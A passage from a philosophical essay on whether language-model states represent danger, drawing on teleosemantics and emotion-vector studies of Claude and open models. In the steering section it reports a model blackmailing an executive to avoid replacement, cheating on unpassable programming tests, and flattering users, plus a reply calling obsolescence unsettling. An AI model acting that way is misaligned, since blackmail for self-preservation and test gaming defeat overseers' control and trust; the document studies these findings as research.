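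In their view, adding a camera or a database would not be enough. It would connect the word "gas" to an image or an entry, and we would then have to explain what the image or entry represents. They think a state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing, perhaps indirectly, and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet. Some of the people who wrote about gas leaks had smelt one, and others had read about them, so the text carries information about leaks. Similarly, most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because other people have told us about it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises the difficulty that people often write about things that are absent,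 past or imaginary. Text therefore carries a lot of information about what gas leaks are like, but much less about whether there is one in a particular kitchen.

The second condition is harder. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next fragment of text, from any ultimate function it serves by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. They argue that fine-tuning can select internal states for ultimate functions and, more tentatively, that pretraining can too.

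### What predicting text selects for

There are far more ways to describe a gas leak than kinds of gas leak. It is therefore more efficient for a model to have one internal state for the leak and work out the likely words from that than to memorise each description. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that text prediction may favour states that track what the text is about.

Their best evidence comes from the board game Othello. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules, and it learned to predict mostly legal moves. They then trained probes, small separate programs that used the network's internal activity to guess whether each square was black, white or empty. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, these guesses were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Neel Nanda and colleagues later altered the activity so that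 a square belonging to the opponent counted as the player's own. The network's predictions changed to suit the altered board, so it was using this information to predict moves.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that Othello is an unusually favourable case, because it has fixed rules and a small set of pieces and positions. It is also favourable because a list of moves settles where every piece is, even if no one ever played them on a board, whereas a message about a gas leak does not settle whether there is a leak. The woman and the boy send the same words, and pretraining would teach the model to make the same predictions after both messages. If the Othello result carries over, it suggests that a pretrained model can track the situation a text describes, which may not exist.

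Williams is more sceptical about pretraining. Following Shea, Williams identifies a system's task by the outcomes its training reinforced. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone knew. A model that still completed "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland, but pretraining would not correct it, because pretraining corrects a model only for mispredicting what people write. Likewise, if everyone writes that the fridge gas is poisonous, pretraining will teach a model to predict their warnings whether or not the gas is poisonous.

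Some states in a pretrained model may be about things other than words. Williams points out that a model might predict the answer of someone who is bad at geography by first identifying the true capital and then selecting a likely mistake. A model might also compute whether a situation is dangerous in order to predict what a reckless character would say about it. One of its states would then have the function of tracking danger, which would serve the whole model's function of predicting text.

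Experiments could help show whether a model works like this. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector to its internal activity. When they added the same vector while the model was dealing with China, "Beijing" became a more likely answer. The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. The model was evidently using some relation between countries and capitals, but this could be a relation between the places or between their names.

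Williams suggests testing whether a model represents real capitals or common word pairs by using countries whose names may appear more often with another city than with the capital, such as Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos. Researchers could adjust the model's internal activity to fit either the real capitals or the common word pairs better, and see which change improves its performance more. For a model that has had only pretraining, performance has to be measured by how well it predicts text, not by how true its answers are. In 2023 Chen and colleagues did part of this. They pushed models' activity away from the true coordinates of a city and found that the models got worse at naming the country. But they scored the answers by their truth, although the models had never been fine-tuned, and they did not test the rival explanation about word pairs.

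The same method could work for the gas-leak pattern. Researchers would need some hazards that are more serious than people's writing suggests and some that are less serious. They could then adjust the pattern to fit either the accident figures or the amount of alarmed writing about each hazard.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, argues that language models have trouble meeting the requirement of a suitable selection history. It concludes that the features of pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together. On this view, the pattern represents talk of danger and is accurate in the case of the boy and the fridge.

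This conclusion is attractive, given what pretraining rewards, but its strength depends on what counts as a statistic. Suppose a user writes that the boiler flame has turned a lazy yellow and that the cat won't wake up. The message describes signs of carbon monoxide without using any alarming words. Another user wants help with a review that calls a new album "a toxic, explosive gas leak of a record". If the pattern appeared for the boiler and not for the album, it would not just be tracking alarming words. It might still be tracking more complicated statistics, but in that broad sense everything a model learns in pretraining is a statistic of text, including the position of the pieces in Othello. Nanda's result makes much more sense if we say that the network tracked the board.

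*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* accepts that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth, but argues that language models meet five conditions drawn from different theories of representation, including carrying information, affecting behaviour and having a history of selection. Meeting these conditions does not alone settle what a state represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, note that Fodor's disjunction problem arises for large AI models too, because correlations alone don't fix content. They also cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of chance correlations between a model's activity and other properties grows as models get larger. A probe trained to detect danger only on sincere messages in the usual words might instead detect talk of danger. To find out, researchers would need to test it on jokes and album reviews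 that use the same words.

### What human raters select for

Coelho Mollo and Millière begin their argument from fine-tuning with a simplified example in which judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. Training then makes the preferred answers more likely. States that help produce true answers persist because of the information they carry, so whether they perform their function depends on the world and not just on the text. Such a model may still often give false answers, just as fear can represent danger despite many false alarms. The argument applies only to subjects on which the judges cared about accuracy.

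Williams largely agrees. If a rater marks an answer down because it is false, its falsehood helps explain why the model stops giving similar answers. A rater who had heard about Kraków would mark "Warsaw" down no matter how many people still wrote it. The philosopher Patrick Butlin made a similar distinction in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2023). He argued that a model that just continues text performs only linguistic tasks and so cannot represent things like kitchens, but that a chatbot may have tasks that concern the world. He also thought that a chatbot could share our concepts through language, much as someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms because other people can tell the difference.

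According to *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, fine-tuning changes what a model's features represent, but it redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and in judgements of the model's answers. There is a strong argument for this: raters can mark down a falsehood only if they think it is false. If they all believe the fridge gas is poisonous, they will prefer an answer that tells the man to get out over one that correctly tells him not to worry. The frog's case is different, because a pellet doesn't feed a frog however much it looks like a fly. Training rewards a false answer that raters believe as much as it rewards a true one.

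Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, similarly objects that a language model's selection history is connected to the world through human raters. Cojocariu thinks teleosemantics became credible by explaining creatures that feed and flee, and loses its explanatory force when systems are selected for producing adequate language.

Borrowing can't be the whole problem, because people also borrow beliefs from each other. If a father tells his daughter that foxgloves are poisonous, she comes to represent them as poisonous, not as something her father believes to be poisonous, and if he is wrong, her belief is false too. Unlike a language model, though, she inherited an evolved ability to learn from others, which helped her ancestors only when what they heard was true. Her belief can get a derived function from that ability.

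If functions come only from feedback, nothing in the training sets a standard beyond the raters' judgements. The designers' intentions might provide one. Suppose an engineer calibrates a new thermometer against an old one that reads two degrees too high. The two then agree, but the new thermometer is wrong, because the engineer made it to measure temperature, not to copy the old one. If developers want accurate answers and use raters only to get them, the pattern may likewise have the function of tracking danger, in which case it is wrong about the fridge. The designers' general intention can't give different components different functions, but it may be enough to settle whether they all have the function of tracking the truth or people's beliefs.

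"What people take to be dangerous" is also ambiguous, because it can mean what most people believe is dangerous or what a rater would judge to be dangerous. Suppose the man adds that the fire service has tested the gas and found it harmless. Most people still think it is poisonous, but a sensible rater who read this message would prefer an answer based on the tests. Fine-tuning would then teach the model to follow the evidence rather than popular opinion. If the pattern disappeared when the man mentioned the tests, that would be evidence that it doesn't represent popular opinion. It could still represent either danger or what a rater would judge to be dangerous.

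Raters read users' messages but can't check their kitchens for leaks, so they would want the chatbot to give the boy the same warning as the woman. As a result, fine-tuning never corrects the pattern for appearing when there is no leak. A monkey's fear, by contrast, helped only when there was something to flee from. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument therefore works better for general facts, such as that mains gas can explode, than for facts about one user's kitchen. At most, it seems to show that the pattern represents the situation in the message as dangerous. The pattern would then be right about the boy's message, although there is no leak, and wrong about the fridge. This might change if developers also trained the model on users' reports of what had happened to them.

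The danger in these messages is also to the user, not the chatbot. Even if the pattern represents danger, its content is closer to that of recognising that a friend who phones about a smell of gas is in danger than to that of the friend's own fear.

The pattern may not represent danger, even though the chatbot's warning is plainly about gas. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that language models have mental states that are about anything, but argues that their sentences can still be meaningful because they belong to a language that already exists. "Gas" means gas in English, so the warning can be about gas even if nothing inside the model is.

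None of these works discusses a gas leak, so the table applies their general claims to the pattern.

| View | After pretraining alone | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Perhaps danger, if tracking it made text easier to predict | Danger, if raters cared about accuracy on the subject |
| Williams | Danger or patterns of words, depending on which the model relies on | More likely danger |
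| Butlin | Nothing beyond language | Danger, if the chatbot's task concerns the user's safety |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | Patterns of words | What people take to be dangerous |
| *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* | Probably something in the world | Probably something in the world |

### Rewards that don't depend on opinion

The argument that fine-tuning follows belief applies only where people's judgements determine the reward. When developers train a model to write programs, they can reward the model automatically if its program passes the tests. A program that doesn't run will fail them, even if every programmer expected it to work.

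In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from combinations of images, language, bodily positions and actions. Some of these models' states persist because they help the robot choose actions that change the world in a certain way. A camera or a robotic body makes a difference only if the states persisted because they helped the robot succeed.

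Suppose a household robot has a gas sensor, and its training rewards it whenever it lowers the level of gas in a kitchen. It would get no reward for responding to the boy's joke, because there would be no gas to remove. People's beliefs about the gas would not affect the reward either, so the robot's internal state could represent gas in the room. But it would not yet represent danger, because the robot would get the same reward for removing the harmless gas from the fridge if the sensor detected it. For the state to represent danger, the training would have to include other hazards, such as fires and loose stair carpets, and reward the robot for keeping people from harm. The argument that a monkey's fear represents danger relied on similar variety.

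Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that if language models represent things, what they represent may not match any human concept, because their training differs so much from anything in our history. The gas-leak pattern might track situations in which raters prefer short, firm instructions. These would include gas leaks and swallowed bleach, but perhaps also a pan of milk about to boil over. If the pattern also appeared for the milk, "danger" would be only the nearest English word for what it represents.

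## What do experiments on emotion in language models show?

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have found real patterns that resemble the imaginary gas-leak pattern. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading language model at the time. They say that it has "functional emotions", meaning that internal states corresponding to emotion concepts lead it to express itself and behave somewhat as a person with those emotions would. They don't claim that it feels anything.

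Researchers can find out what triggers such a state by testing the finished model. Finding out what training shaped the state to do is harder, because it requires evidence about the training itself.

### How the researchers found the vectors

The team had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". The model wrote twelve stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, for a total of 205,200 stories. The team banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, dialogue and bodily sensations.

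The team then ran the stories through the model and recorded its internal activity as vectors, mostly at a layer about two-thirds of the way through. For each emotion e, they calculated

v_e = a_e − (a_1 + a_2 + … + a_171)/171

where a_e is the average activity for the stories about that emotion. The result is an emotion vector, the direction in which the model's activity shifts when a story is about that emotion. The team also removed the main patterns of activity that they found in emotionally neutral dialogues. A vector is active to the extent that the model's current activity points in its direction.

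Several checks suggested that the vectors reflected more than quirks of the stories. In a large collection of other documents, the passages that most strongly activated a vector illustrated the right emotion. The "desperate" vector made words like "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely to come next, and the "sad" vector made "grief" and "lonely" more likely. The team also wrote twelve messages that suggested an emotion without naming it. A message about the death of a dog activated "sad", and one about someone breaking into the user's flat activated "afraid". All twelve activated "loving", perhaps because the assistant tends to reply with sympathy.

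### What sets the vectors off

In one test, a user says that they feel great after taking Tylenol (a brand of paracetamol) and asks for help getting more. The dose is a safe 1,000 milligrams in one version and a life-threatening 8,000 in the other. In the model's later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, and the difference was greatest just before the reply. The two messages differ by a single digit and the user sounds cheerful in both, so the vector was not just responding to alarming words. It could still have been tracking what people believe to be dangerous rather than actual danger.

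The difference might reflect the alarmed reply the model was about to write. The team studied this using eight messages in which the user's feelings should differ from the assistant's, such as one from a user who dismisses weeks of sharp chest pains. The vectors' activity just before the reply was only weakly correlated with their activity at the end of the user's message (0.11), but strongly correlated with their activity during the reply (0.87). So some of the Tylenol result probably reflects the coming reply. But the "terrified" vector had already become more active while the model was processing the user's message, which suggests it was also responding to the situation.

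The vectors' activity also changes quickly, mostly following whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. A person who has had terrible news, by contrast, stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The team looked for a more lasting state by training a classifier on dialogues in which some characters hid their emotions. The classifier did well on similar dialogues, but the ordinary documents it scored highest had little emotional content. A lasting state may be unnecessary, because the model can draw on its activity from earlier in a conversation.

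### Do other models have similar states?

Psychologists often describe emotions by how pleasant (valence) and how intense (arousal) they are. In Claude, the vectors varied most along a direction that matched people's ratings of valence, and second most along one that matched their ratings of arousal. Several groups have found a similar arrangement in other models.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, asked two models to name the emotion in Reddit comments that people had already labelled. For each pair of emotions, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the two apart from the model's internal activity, and used its accuracy as the distance between them. The resulting map resembled human ratings of valence and arousal more than chance would predict at 36 of 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B. However, the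 map used only the comments whose emotion the model named correctly, which were about 19 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Mistral.

In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) tested whether the arrangement holds for very different kinds of writing. They found directions for emotions using artificial sentences, then looked for the same directions in eight collections of human writing, including English tweets, Hindi short stories and old German plays. The average similarity ranged from 0.83 to 0.94, where 1 means identical directions. They could also change which emotion a model identified in a sentence while largely preserving the sentence's meaning.

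Two groups repeated parts of the Anthropic study on models that anyone can download. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, used a version of Google's Gemma 2 that had only been pretrained. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), van der Ben, Baur and colleagues tested two smaller models, each with two sets of stories. The table gives the correlations with human ratings, using the highest values at any layer for the two smaller models. Their two values for arousal come from the two sets of stories.

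| Model | Pleasantness | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, pretraining only | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.21 or 0.41 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.17 or 0.45 |

The result for pleasantness is robust. The result for arousal depends on the stories used, and Hollowell does not count it as replicated, because it appeared only in the later layers and only with the full set of emotions.

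Even a perfect match would not show what any one vector represents. The vectors for "afraid" and "sad" could be the same distance apart whether they represented danger and loss, frightened and sad people, or just the kinds of words that appear in stories about them. Hollowell found that much of the arrangement is present in the fixed list of numbers Gemma assigns to each fragment of text before any layer processes it. Vectors made from these lists alone had a correlation of 0.48 with pleasantness, though only 0.18 with arousal.

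Hollowell also found that a vector's strongest response can be misleading. For 90 of the 171 vectors, the item that activated the vector most in a large collection of text was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a word like "the". A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". Overall, the vectors still picked out emotional passages, and they picked out such uninformative items less often than random directions did. The sixteen vectors related to fear shared so many of their top passages that Hollowell compares them to "a single racing-heart detector". Gemma's vectors were responding to descriptions of a racing heart, however, whereas human fear, on Prinz's theory, registers the racing heart itself.

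### What happens when researchers add a vector

Steering means adding a vector to a model's internal activity, or subtracting it, to see how the model's behaviour changes. Sofroniew and colleagues first used it to study preferences. They asked Claude to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and turned its choices into ratings like those of chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Ratings tended to be higher for activities that activated the "blissful" vector and lower for those that activated the "hostile" vector. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

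Steering also changed how often the model misbehaved. In one simulated workplace, the assistant was about to lose its position and could blackmail the executive responsible. Without steering, an early version of the model did so in 22 per cent of trials. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72 per cent, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to zero. Adding "calm" also lowered the rate to zero, while subtracting it raised the rate to 66 per cent. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so negative feeling alone does not explain the effect.

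In another experiment, the model was given programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the team strongly subtracted "desperate" and about 70 per cent when they strongly added it. Some of the cheating answers after this steering contained no emotional language. On a test of flattery, adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model agree with users too readily, and subtracting them made it harsh.

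Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered nine small models from five families, and all nine shifted in the expected direction. A separate emotion classifier detected the expected change in 37 of 40 comparisons. In the smallest model, GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, doubling the strength of a "calm" vector reduced the probability that an aggressive text was angry from 0.95 to 0.04. Strong steering also made some models repeat themselves or write nonsense. Unlike Claude, none of the small models had opposite vectors for opposite emotions such as "happy" and "sad", so their emotion concepts may be less clearly organised.

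Steering shows that a state has effects, but not why training produced it. If an electrode in a rat's brain makes the rat freeze, we learn what that part of the brain can do, but not which past benefit explains why rats have it. Claude's developers presumably never rewarded blackmail, so the fact that the "desperate" vector leads to blackmail probably doesn't explain why the vector exists. More likely, pretraining produced a state that helps predict what desperate people say and do, and the assistant's behaviour depends on the same state.

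The steering results show that other parts of the model use these vectors, as Millikan's theory requires. If the later layers ignored the "desperate" vector, adding it would not change the model's output. But on that theory, what the vectors represent also depends on how those parts helped preserve the vectors during training.

### What did training set the vectors up for?

The best evidence comes from comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the same vectors in the pretrained version of Claude and in the finished assistant. The vectors' activity in the two versions had a correlation of 0.83 for neutral questions and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. Fine-tuning increased the activity of vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and reduced that of "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". When a user asked how the model felt about possibly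 being discontinued, the pretrained version's reply was that it had no strong sense of self-preservation. The finished assistant's reply was that, if it had something like continuous experience, there would be "something unsettling about obsolescence".

This comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing before and after fine-tuning. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) tested something close to this by computing the vectors separately in six Gemma 2 models, a pretrained and a fine-tuned version at each of three sizes. At the layers used for the main analysis, fine-tuning changed none of the planned measures by more than the minimum Hollowell had set in advance for a meaningful change. The similarities between emotions were almost the same in every version.

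The vectors, or at least the relations between them, mostly come from pretraining. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that they form then because representing a character's emotion helps the model predict the text. A frustrated customer, for example, writes differently from a satisfied one. If feedback can confer functions, the vectors probably got a function from improving such predictions. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested whether the vectors formed because they improved predictions or only formed alongside other states that did.

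Fine-tuning seems mainly to change when the vectors become active, but it can also change how often a model expresses distress. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) compared pretrained and fine-tuned models by having them continue the same half-written, frustrated answers and measuring how emotional the continuations were. Hollowell reports that the pretrained versions of three model families were about equally prone to distress, but fine-tuning made Gemma more prone to it. Fine-tuning may have given Gemma's existing states new triggers without changing what they represent.

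*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* provides similar evidence from artificial rewards. Researchers trained language models to move through mazes made of emotionally neutral symbols, rewarding some moves and punishing others. The internal direction associated with punishment lined up with the vectors for negative emotions, and adding it made the models more uncertain and more likely to refuse requests. But adding it had the same effects in models that had not been trained on the maze. The rewards therefore seem to have used an existing state, much as a dog bite can make a child's existing fear respond to barking.

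### Recognising fear and being in danger

A doctor who reads a frightened patient's letter can apply the concept of fear to the patient without being afraid herself. If a fire broke out in her surgery, her own fear would represent danger to herself. The Anthropic team derived the "afraid" vector from stories about frightened characters, so we would naturally expect it to represent that somebody is afraid, as the doctor's concept does.

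The Tylenol result complicates this, because the user is in danger but not afraid. The "terrified" vector may have represented the danger. It may instead have represented the concept of fear, which for people includes what usually causes fear, so a reader who learns how much the cheerful user has taken may well think of terror. Sofroniew and colleagues favour a broad interpretation like the second, in which a vector represents an emotion concept and becomes active whenever that concept is relevant, either because someone expresses the emotion or because the situation would normally provoke it. On both interpretations, the danger is to the user, not the model.

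To find out whose emotions the vectors represent, the team generated dialogues between a person and an AI assistant and varied the two speakers' emotions independently. The model used similar vectors for the current speaker's emotion, whether that speaker was the person or the assistant, and a different set, nearly at right angles to these, for the other speaker's emotion. Replacing the person and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. The original vectors from the stories were closer to those for the current speaker. The model therefore distinguishes the current speaker from the other one, but the team found no vectors reserved for the assistant.

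This is weaker evidence against a representation of danger to oneself than it might seem. A radar detector's beep concerns the driver of whichever car it sounds in. Similarly, the "afraid" vector might concern the assistant when it is active during the assistant's turn, and the user when it is active during the user's. But even then, the vector could represent that the assistant is afraid, or will sound afraid, rather than that the assistant is in danger.

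In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector became active when the executive begged a colleague to keep a secret, and again when the assistant considered its own situation. Both activations could be explained as storytelling, since a novelist writing the scene would also need to represent a desperate character's predicament, despite not being in it. It is harder to explain that way why the vector became active during an ordinary programming task, when the assistant noticed that it had used up much of the text it was allowed to process. That limit was real and threatened the assistant's own work, but this doesn't settle whether anything was at stake for the model.

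*The Pain Axis* (2026) reports a more systematic comparison across 25 models. In all of them, a direction associated with pain was more active when someone directed harm at the model than when a user was suffering, and in 23 it was also more active than for neutral messages. But the researchers measured this just before the model replied, when the assistant was about to become the speaker, so they acknowledge that the direction might represent the pain of whoever is speaking. That would fit the Anthropic team's finding about dialogues. The choice of text may also matter. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) uses third-person passages because having a model write in the first person, or play a role, can shift the direction that researchers find.

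Asking models about their emotional states reveals little about those states. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tested this in models with seven or eight billion weights by adding states of pain, sadness or fear and asking the models to identify the change. It compared their answers with those they gave from the text alone. In 106 of 108 combinations of model, emotion, wording and strength, the added state never led to a correct answer where the text alone had not, and in each of the other two it did so once. This is a good reason not to rely on what such models say about their states, but the states may still represent danger, just as a rat's fear can even though the rat can't report it.

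A better test would use cases in which the user is either in danger or afraid, but not both. In the cheerful overdose, the user is in danger but not afraid, whereas the woman at the gate is terrified of a dog that won't hurt her. A state that represents danger to the user should be active only for the overdose, and one that represents the user's fear should be active only for the dog. If the same vector is active for both, as the existing results suggest it might be, it probably represents the broad concept of fear. To test for danger to the assistant itself, researchers would need similar pairs in which the threat is to the assistant and its reply should stay calm.

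### Are these states emotions?

In June 2026, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross argued in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the Anthropic results fall short of showing functional emotions. They hold that emotions have two main functions in animals: interpreting situations according to context, and reorganising how the animal processes information in response. Fear, for instance, narrows attention, speeds up decisions about threats, affects what the animal will remember and prepares it to escape. These changes last longer than a reflex but not as long as a mood.

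Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude interprets situations to some extent. But they think its consistent emotion vectors look more like knowledge of emotion words than like human emotions, which vary widely in the brain. They cite an analysis of hundreds of brain-imaging studies that found no consistent link between particular emotions and particular brain regions. They also say that Claude's vectors change what it writes without reorganising how it processes information, because every pass through the network has the same structure.

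The argument about consistency is the weaker of the two. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged the activity from 1,200 stories for each emotion, and an average can be stable even if the individual cases vary widely. A vector is also a pattern across many units, not a single region. Reichman and colleagues looked at individual units and found that information about emotions was spread widely through the network, which they compared to theories that emotions arise from general-purpose parts of the brain. Teleosemantics requires only that instances of fear share a function, so they don't have to look alike.

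The argument about reorganisation raises a more serious problem, although it partly goes beyond the evidence. The model's calculation follows fixed steps, but its current activity affects how much it draws on each earlier word, and an emotion vector could change that activity. The Anthropic team did not report measuring this effect. Researchers could test whether adding the "afraid" vector makes the model draw more heavily on the threatening parts of a message, or reason for less time before it acts. The steering results already show changes in which responses the model gives and how often, which are among the changes Goldenberg and Gross ask for. But they also want the changes to last, and the available evidence suggests that the vectors are mostly active only briefly.

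They do not require a body, a face or conscious feeling. They point out that a crowd has no body of its own, yet under threat it can show a kind of collective fear, in which its attention narrows and its decisions speed up. Prinz would be stricter, because a model has no bodily changes to perceive, and Scarantino would ask whether the state takes control of what the model does. A model could fail all three tests for fear and still have a state that represents danger, much as the calm soldier at the circus knows about the tiger. The critique therefore leaves open what the vectors represent.

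### An experiment that would test function

None of these studies followed a vector through training while varying what the training rewarded. Researchers could do so by fine-tuning copies of a small pretrained model on the same messages in the same order. The messages would come from frightened and cheerful users, with some of each in danger and some safe. The researchers would reward one copy for replies that protect users from harm, another for replies that suit the user's feelings, and another only for replies of a certain length.

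The researchers would save a checkpoint of each copy at regular intervals. At every checkpoint they would find the "afraid" vector again, in case its direction had changed, and measure how closely its activity followed danger and, separately, the user's fear. If rewards can change what the vector is for, it should come to follow danger more closely in the copy trained to protect users, and fear more closely in the copy trained to respond to feelings. Neither link should grow much stronger in the copy trained to write replies of a certain length.

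A stronger link between the vector and danger could be a by-product of other changes, so the researchers would also need to remove the vector at each checkpoint and see whether the model gets less reward. They would also need to train another copy to protect users, leaving out the vector's effect on the reply when calculating how to adjust the weights. If the vector came to track danger just as closely in this copy, its usefulness would not explain the link. If the link grew only when the calculation included the vector's effect, that would be good evidence that training had strengthened the link because it helped.

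The researchers could then switch the rewards, so that the copy trained to protect users was rewarded for responding to their feelings instead. If feedback had been maintaining the vector's link with danger, the link should weaken.

Pretraining needs a separate experiment, because the vectors already exist when fine-tuning begins. Researchers could train some small models from scratch on stories and others on altered versions in which the characters' emotions no longer help predict what they say or do. If an "afraid" vector formed only in the models trained on the original stories, this would support the suggestion that such vectors exist because they help predict what frightened characters do.

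In the fine-tuning experiment, the copy trained to protect users might instead develop a new direction that tracks danger, leaving the "afraid" vector unchanged. Training would then have produced a state that represents danger without changing what the model's concept of fear represents.

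## Can training recalibrate an emotion in a system that inherited none?

If training gave a model a new state that represents danger, it would not be recalibrating an emotion, because on Prinz's account new calibration files "hijack the emotions that are already in place", and a neural network has no evolved emotions to hijack. It also usually lacks bodily responses such as a racing heart, and it may have no interests that danger could threaten. The lack of any one of these could prevent it from having something like fear, but a theory of what fear represents need not treat them all as essential.

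### Something to recalibrate

Recalibration requires a state that already has its own content, but that state need not have evolved. A spy can use a tune she learned at school as a signal just as easily as an innate behavior like a cough. Pretraining could therefore give a language model the states that later training recalibrates, as evolution does for us.

Sofroniew and colleagues similarly suggest that the emotion vectors may be more than leftovers from pretraining, because the assistant could use them to guide its own actions, much as people use emotions. In Prinz's terms, pretraining would supply the states and fine-tuning would recalibrate them to the assistant's situation.

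The parallel with jealousy is imperfect because a woman's anger was already about how she was faring before it came to represent infidelity, whereas the "afraid" vector probably began as a concept of fear, which applies to anyone. A closer comparison is a man who never feels fear because of brain damage, but has learned from novels when other people do. In a burning building he thinks "most people would be terrified now", and he leaves. If he keeps relying on such thoughts because they keep him safe, on Millikan's rule they may come to represent danger to him. This change of content would turn knowledge about an emotion into something like an emotion, rather than turn one emotion into another.

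Some vectors respond to the assistant's own difficulties. Sofroniew and colleagues searched records of tasks Claude performed during reinforcement learning. The "panicked" vector became active when the assistant had to make someone a moderator and found no user with that name. The "frustrated" vector became active when a program numbered a list without the full stops the task required. But most of the activity in these records came from role-play or emotional material in the prompt. An office worker might also panic over a missing username, so pretraining alone could explain these reactions.

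Fine-tuning also changed the vectors' activity similarly for neutral and emotionally difficult questions (correlation 0.90), though the changes were somewhat larger for the difficult ones. If fine-tuning had built a calibration file for threats to the assistant, we would expect particular vectors to change in particular situations. A general shift towards gloom looks more like a change of temperament, though it could still hide a few specific changes. The comparison also could not have revealed a change of content, because the team assumed that the vectors kept their meaning.

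Zare (2026) argues for a stricter test in *Functional Emotion Without Character*. Under this test, evidence that a system has emotions of its own would have to include internal structure that tracks the system's own operational history and circumstances, and that human emotion concepts do not fully explain. The reason is that a model trained on human writing could learn how fear, anger and shame relate to each other without having any such states. Steering does not rule this out, because a model also uses its emotion concepts to predict text.

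For example, suppose a model tends to fail at tasks that involve long tables. Suppose also that its "afraid" vector comes to activate whenever a long table appears, and that this activation makes the model check its work. Few people write about being afraid of tables, so the model's own failures would explain the link better than human writing would. If the link lasted because the extra checking prevented failures, the vector might have come to represent the risk of failing, with the table only as a trigger.

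Recalibration requires an existing emotion, and a network that starts with random weights has none. If feedback can confer functions, training could still give the network a state that represents danger, so emotional content would not require a prior emotion.

A recalibrated state should keep its old effects. A jealous woman may scowl and raise her voice even when this does nothing about the infidelity. Similarly, the "desperate" vector made blackmail more likely, though presumably nobody had rewarded blackmail. A state built from nothing would have only the effects that its own training produced, so unrewarded but typically fearful behaviour would suggest that training had reused an older state. Such behaviour would not show that the state had new content, since the maze experiments also reused an existing state and may only have given it new triggers.

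### Does fear need a body?

Prinz thinks emotions can occur without a bodily change, because the brain can imitate the perception of one through a pathway Damasio calls the "as-if loop". James had mentioned this possibility for dreams, trances and brain disease, while Damasio suspects that it happens quite regularly. Prinz uses the loop to answer the adrenaline experiments. Anger and happiness may each have their own brain state, normally caused by a particular bodily pattern. If an injection produces only general arousal, a person's interpretation of the situation could put the brain into either state.

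The as-if loop explains how a creature with a body can sometimes have an emotion without a bodily change, but it doesn't explain how a language model could have one without ever having had a body. Prinz compares the loop to forming a visual image of an object that isn't there. A brain state can imitate the perception of a racing heart because racing hearts normally cause that state. In a system that has never had a body, no state has the function of registering bodily changes, so there is nothing to imitate. A language model can represent other people's racing hearts, but a person can do that too without perceiving any change in their own body.

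The body matters less to what fear represents. Prinz accepts that many appraisals are disembodied. Someone can judge that she is in physical danger without any state that registers or controls her body. On his view, her judgement represents danger but is not an emotion. Fear detects danger through bodily changes, but another kind of state could detect it through other features. So even if language models have no emotions by Prinz's definition, they could have states with the same content as fear.

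Some researchers want to give machines a substitute for bodily feeling. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) defines artificial interoception, the sensing of a machine's internal condition, by its function rather than the signal's physical origin. The machine would estimate variables such as its energy, uncertainty and internal load, and keep them within limits. These estimates would also have to shape what it does and learns. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes animals in similar terms. Brains predict what the body will need and act in advance, in ways that range from sweating to buying an umbrella. Having limbs does not guarantee this kind of self-regulation. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) observes that most AI systems focus on planning and carrying out actions, and lack a lasting model of their own internal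 state.

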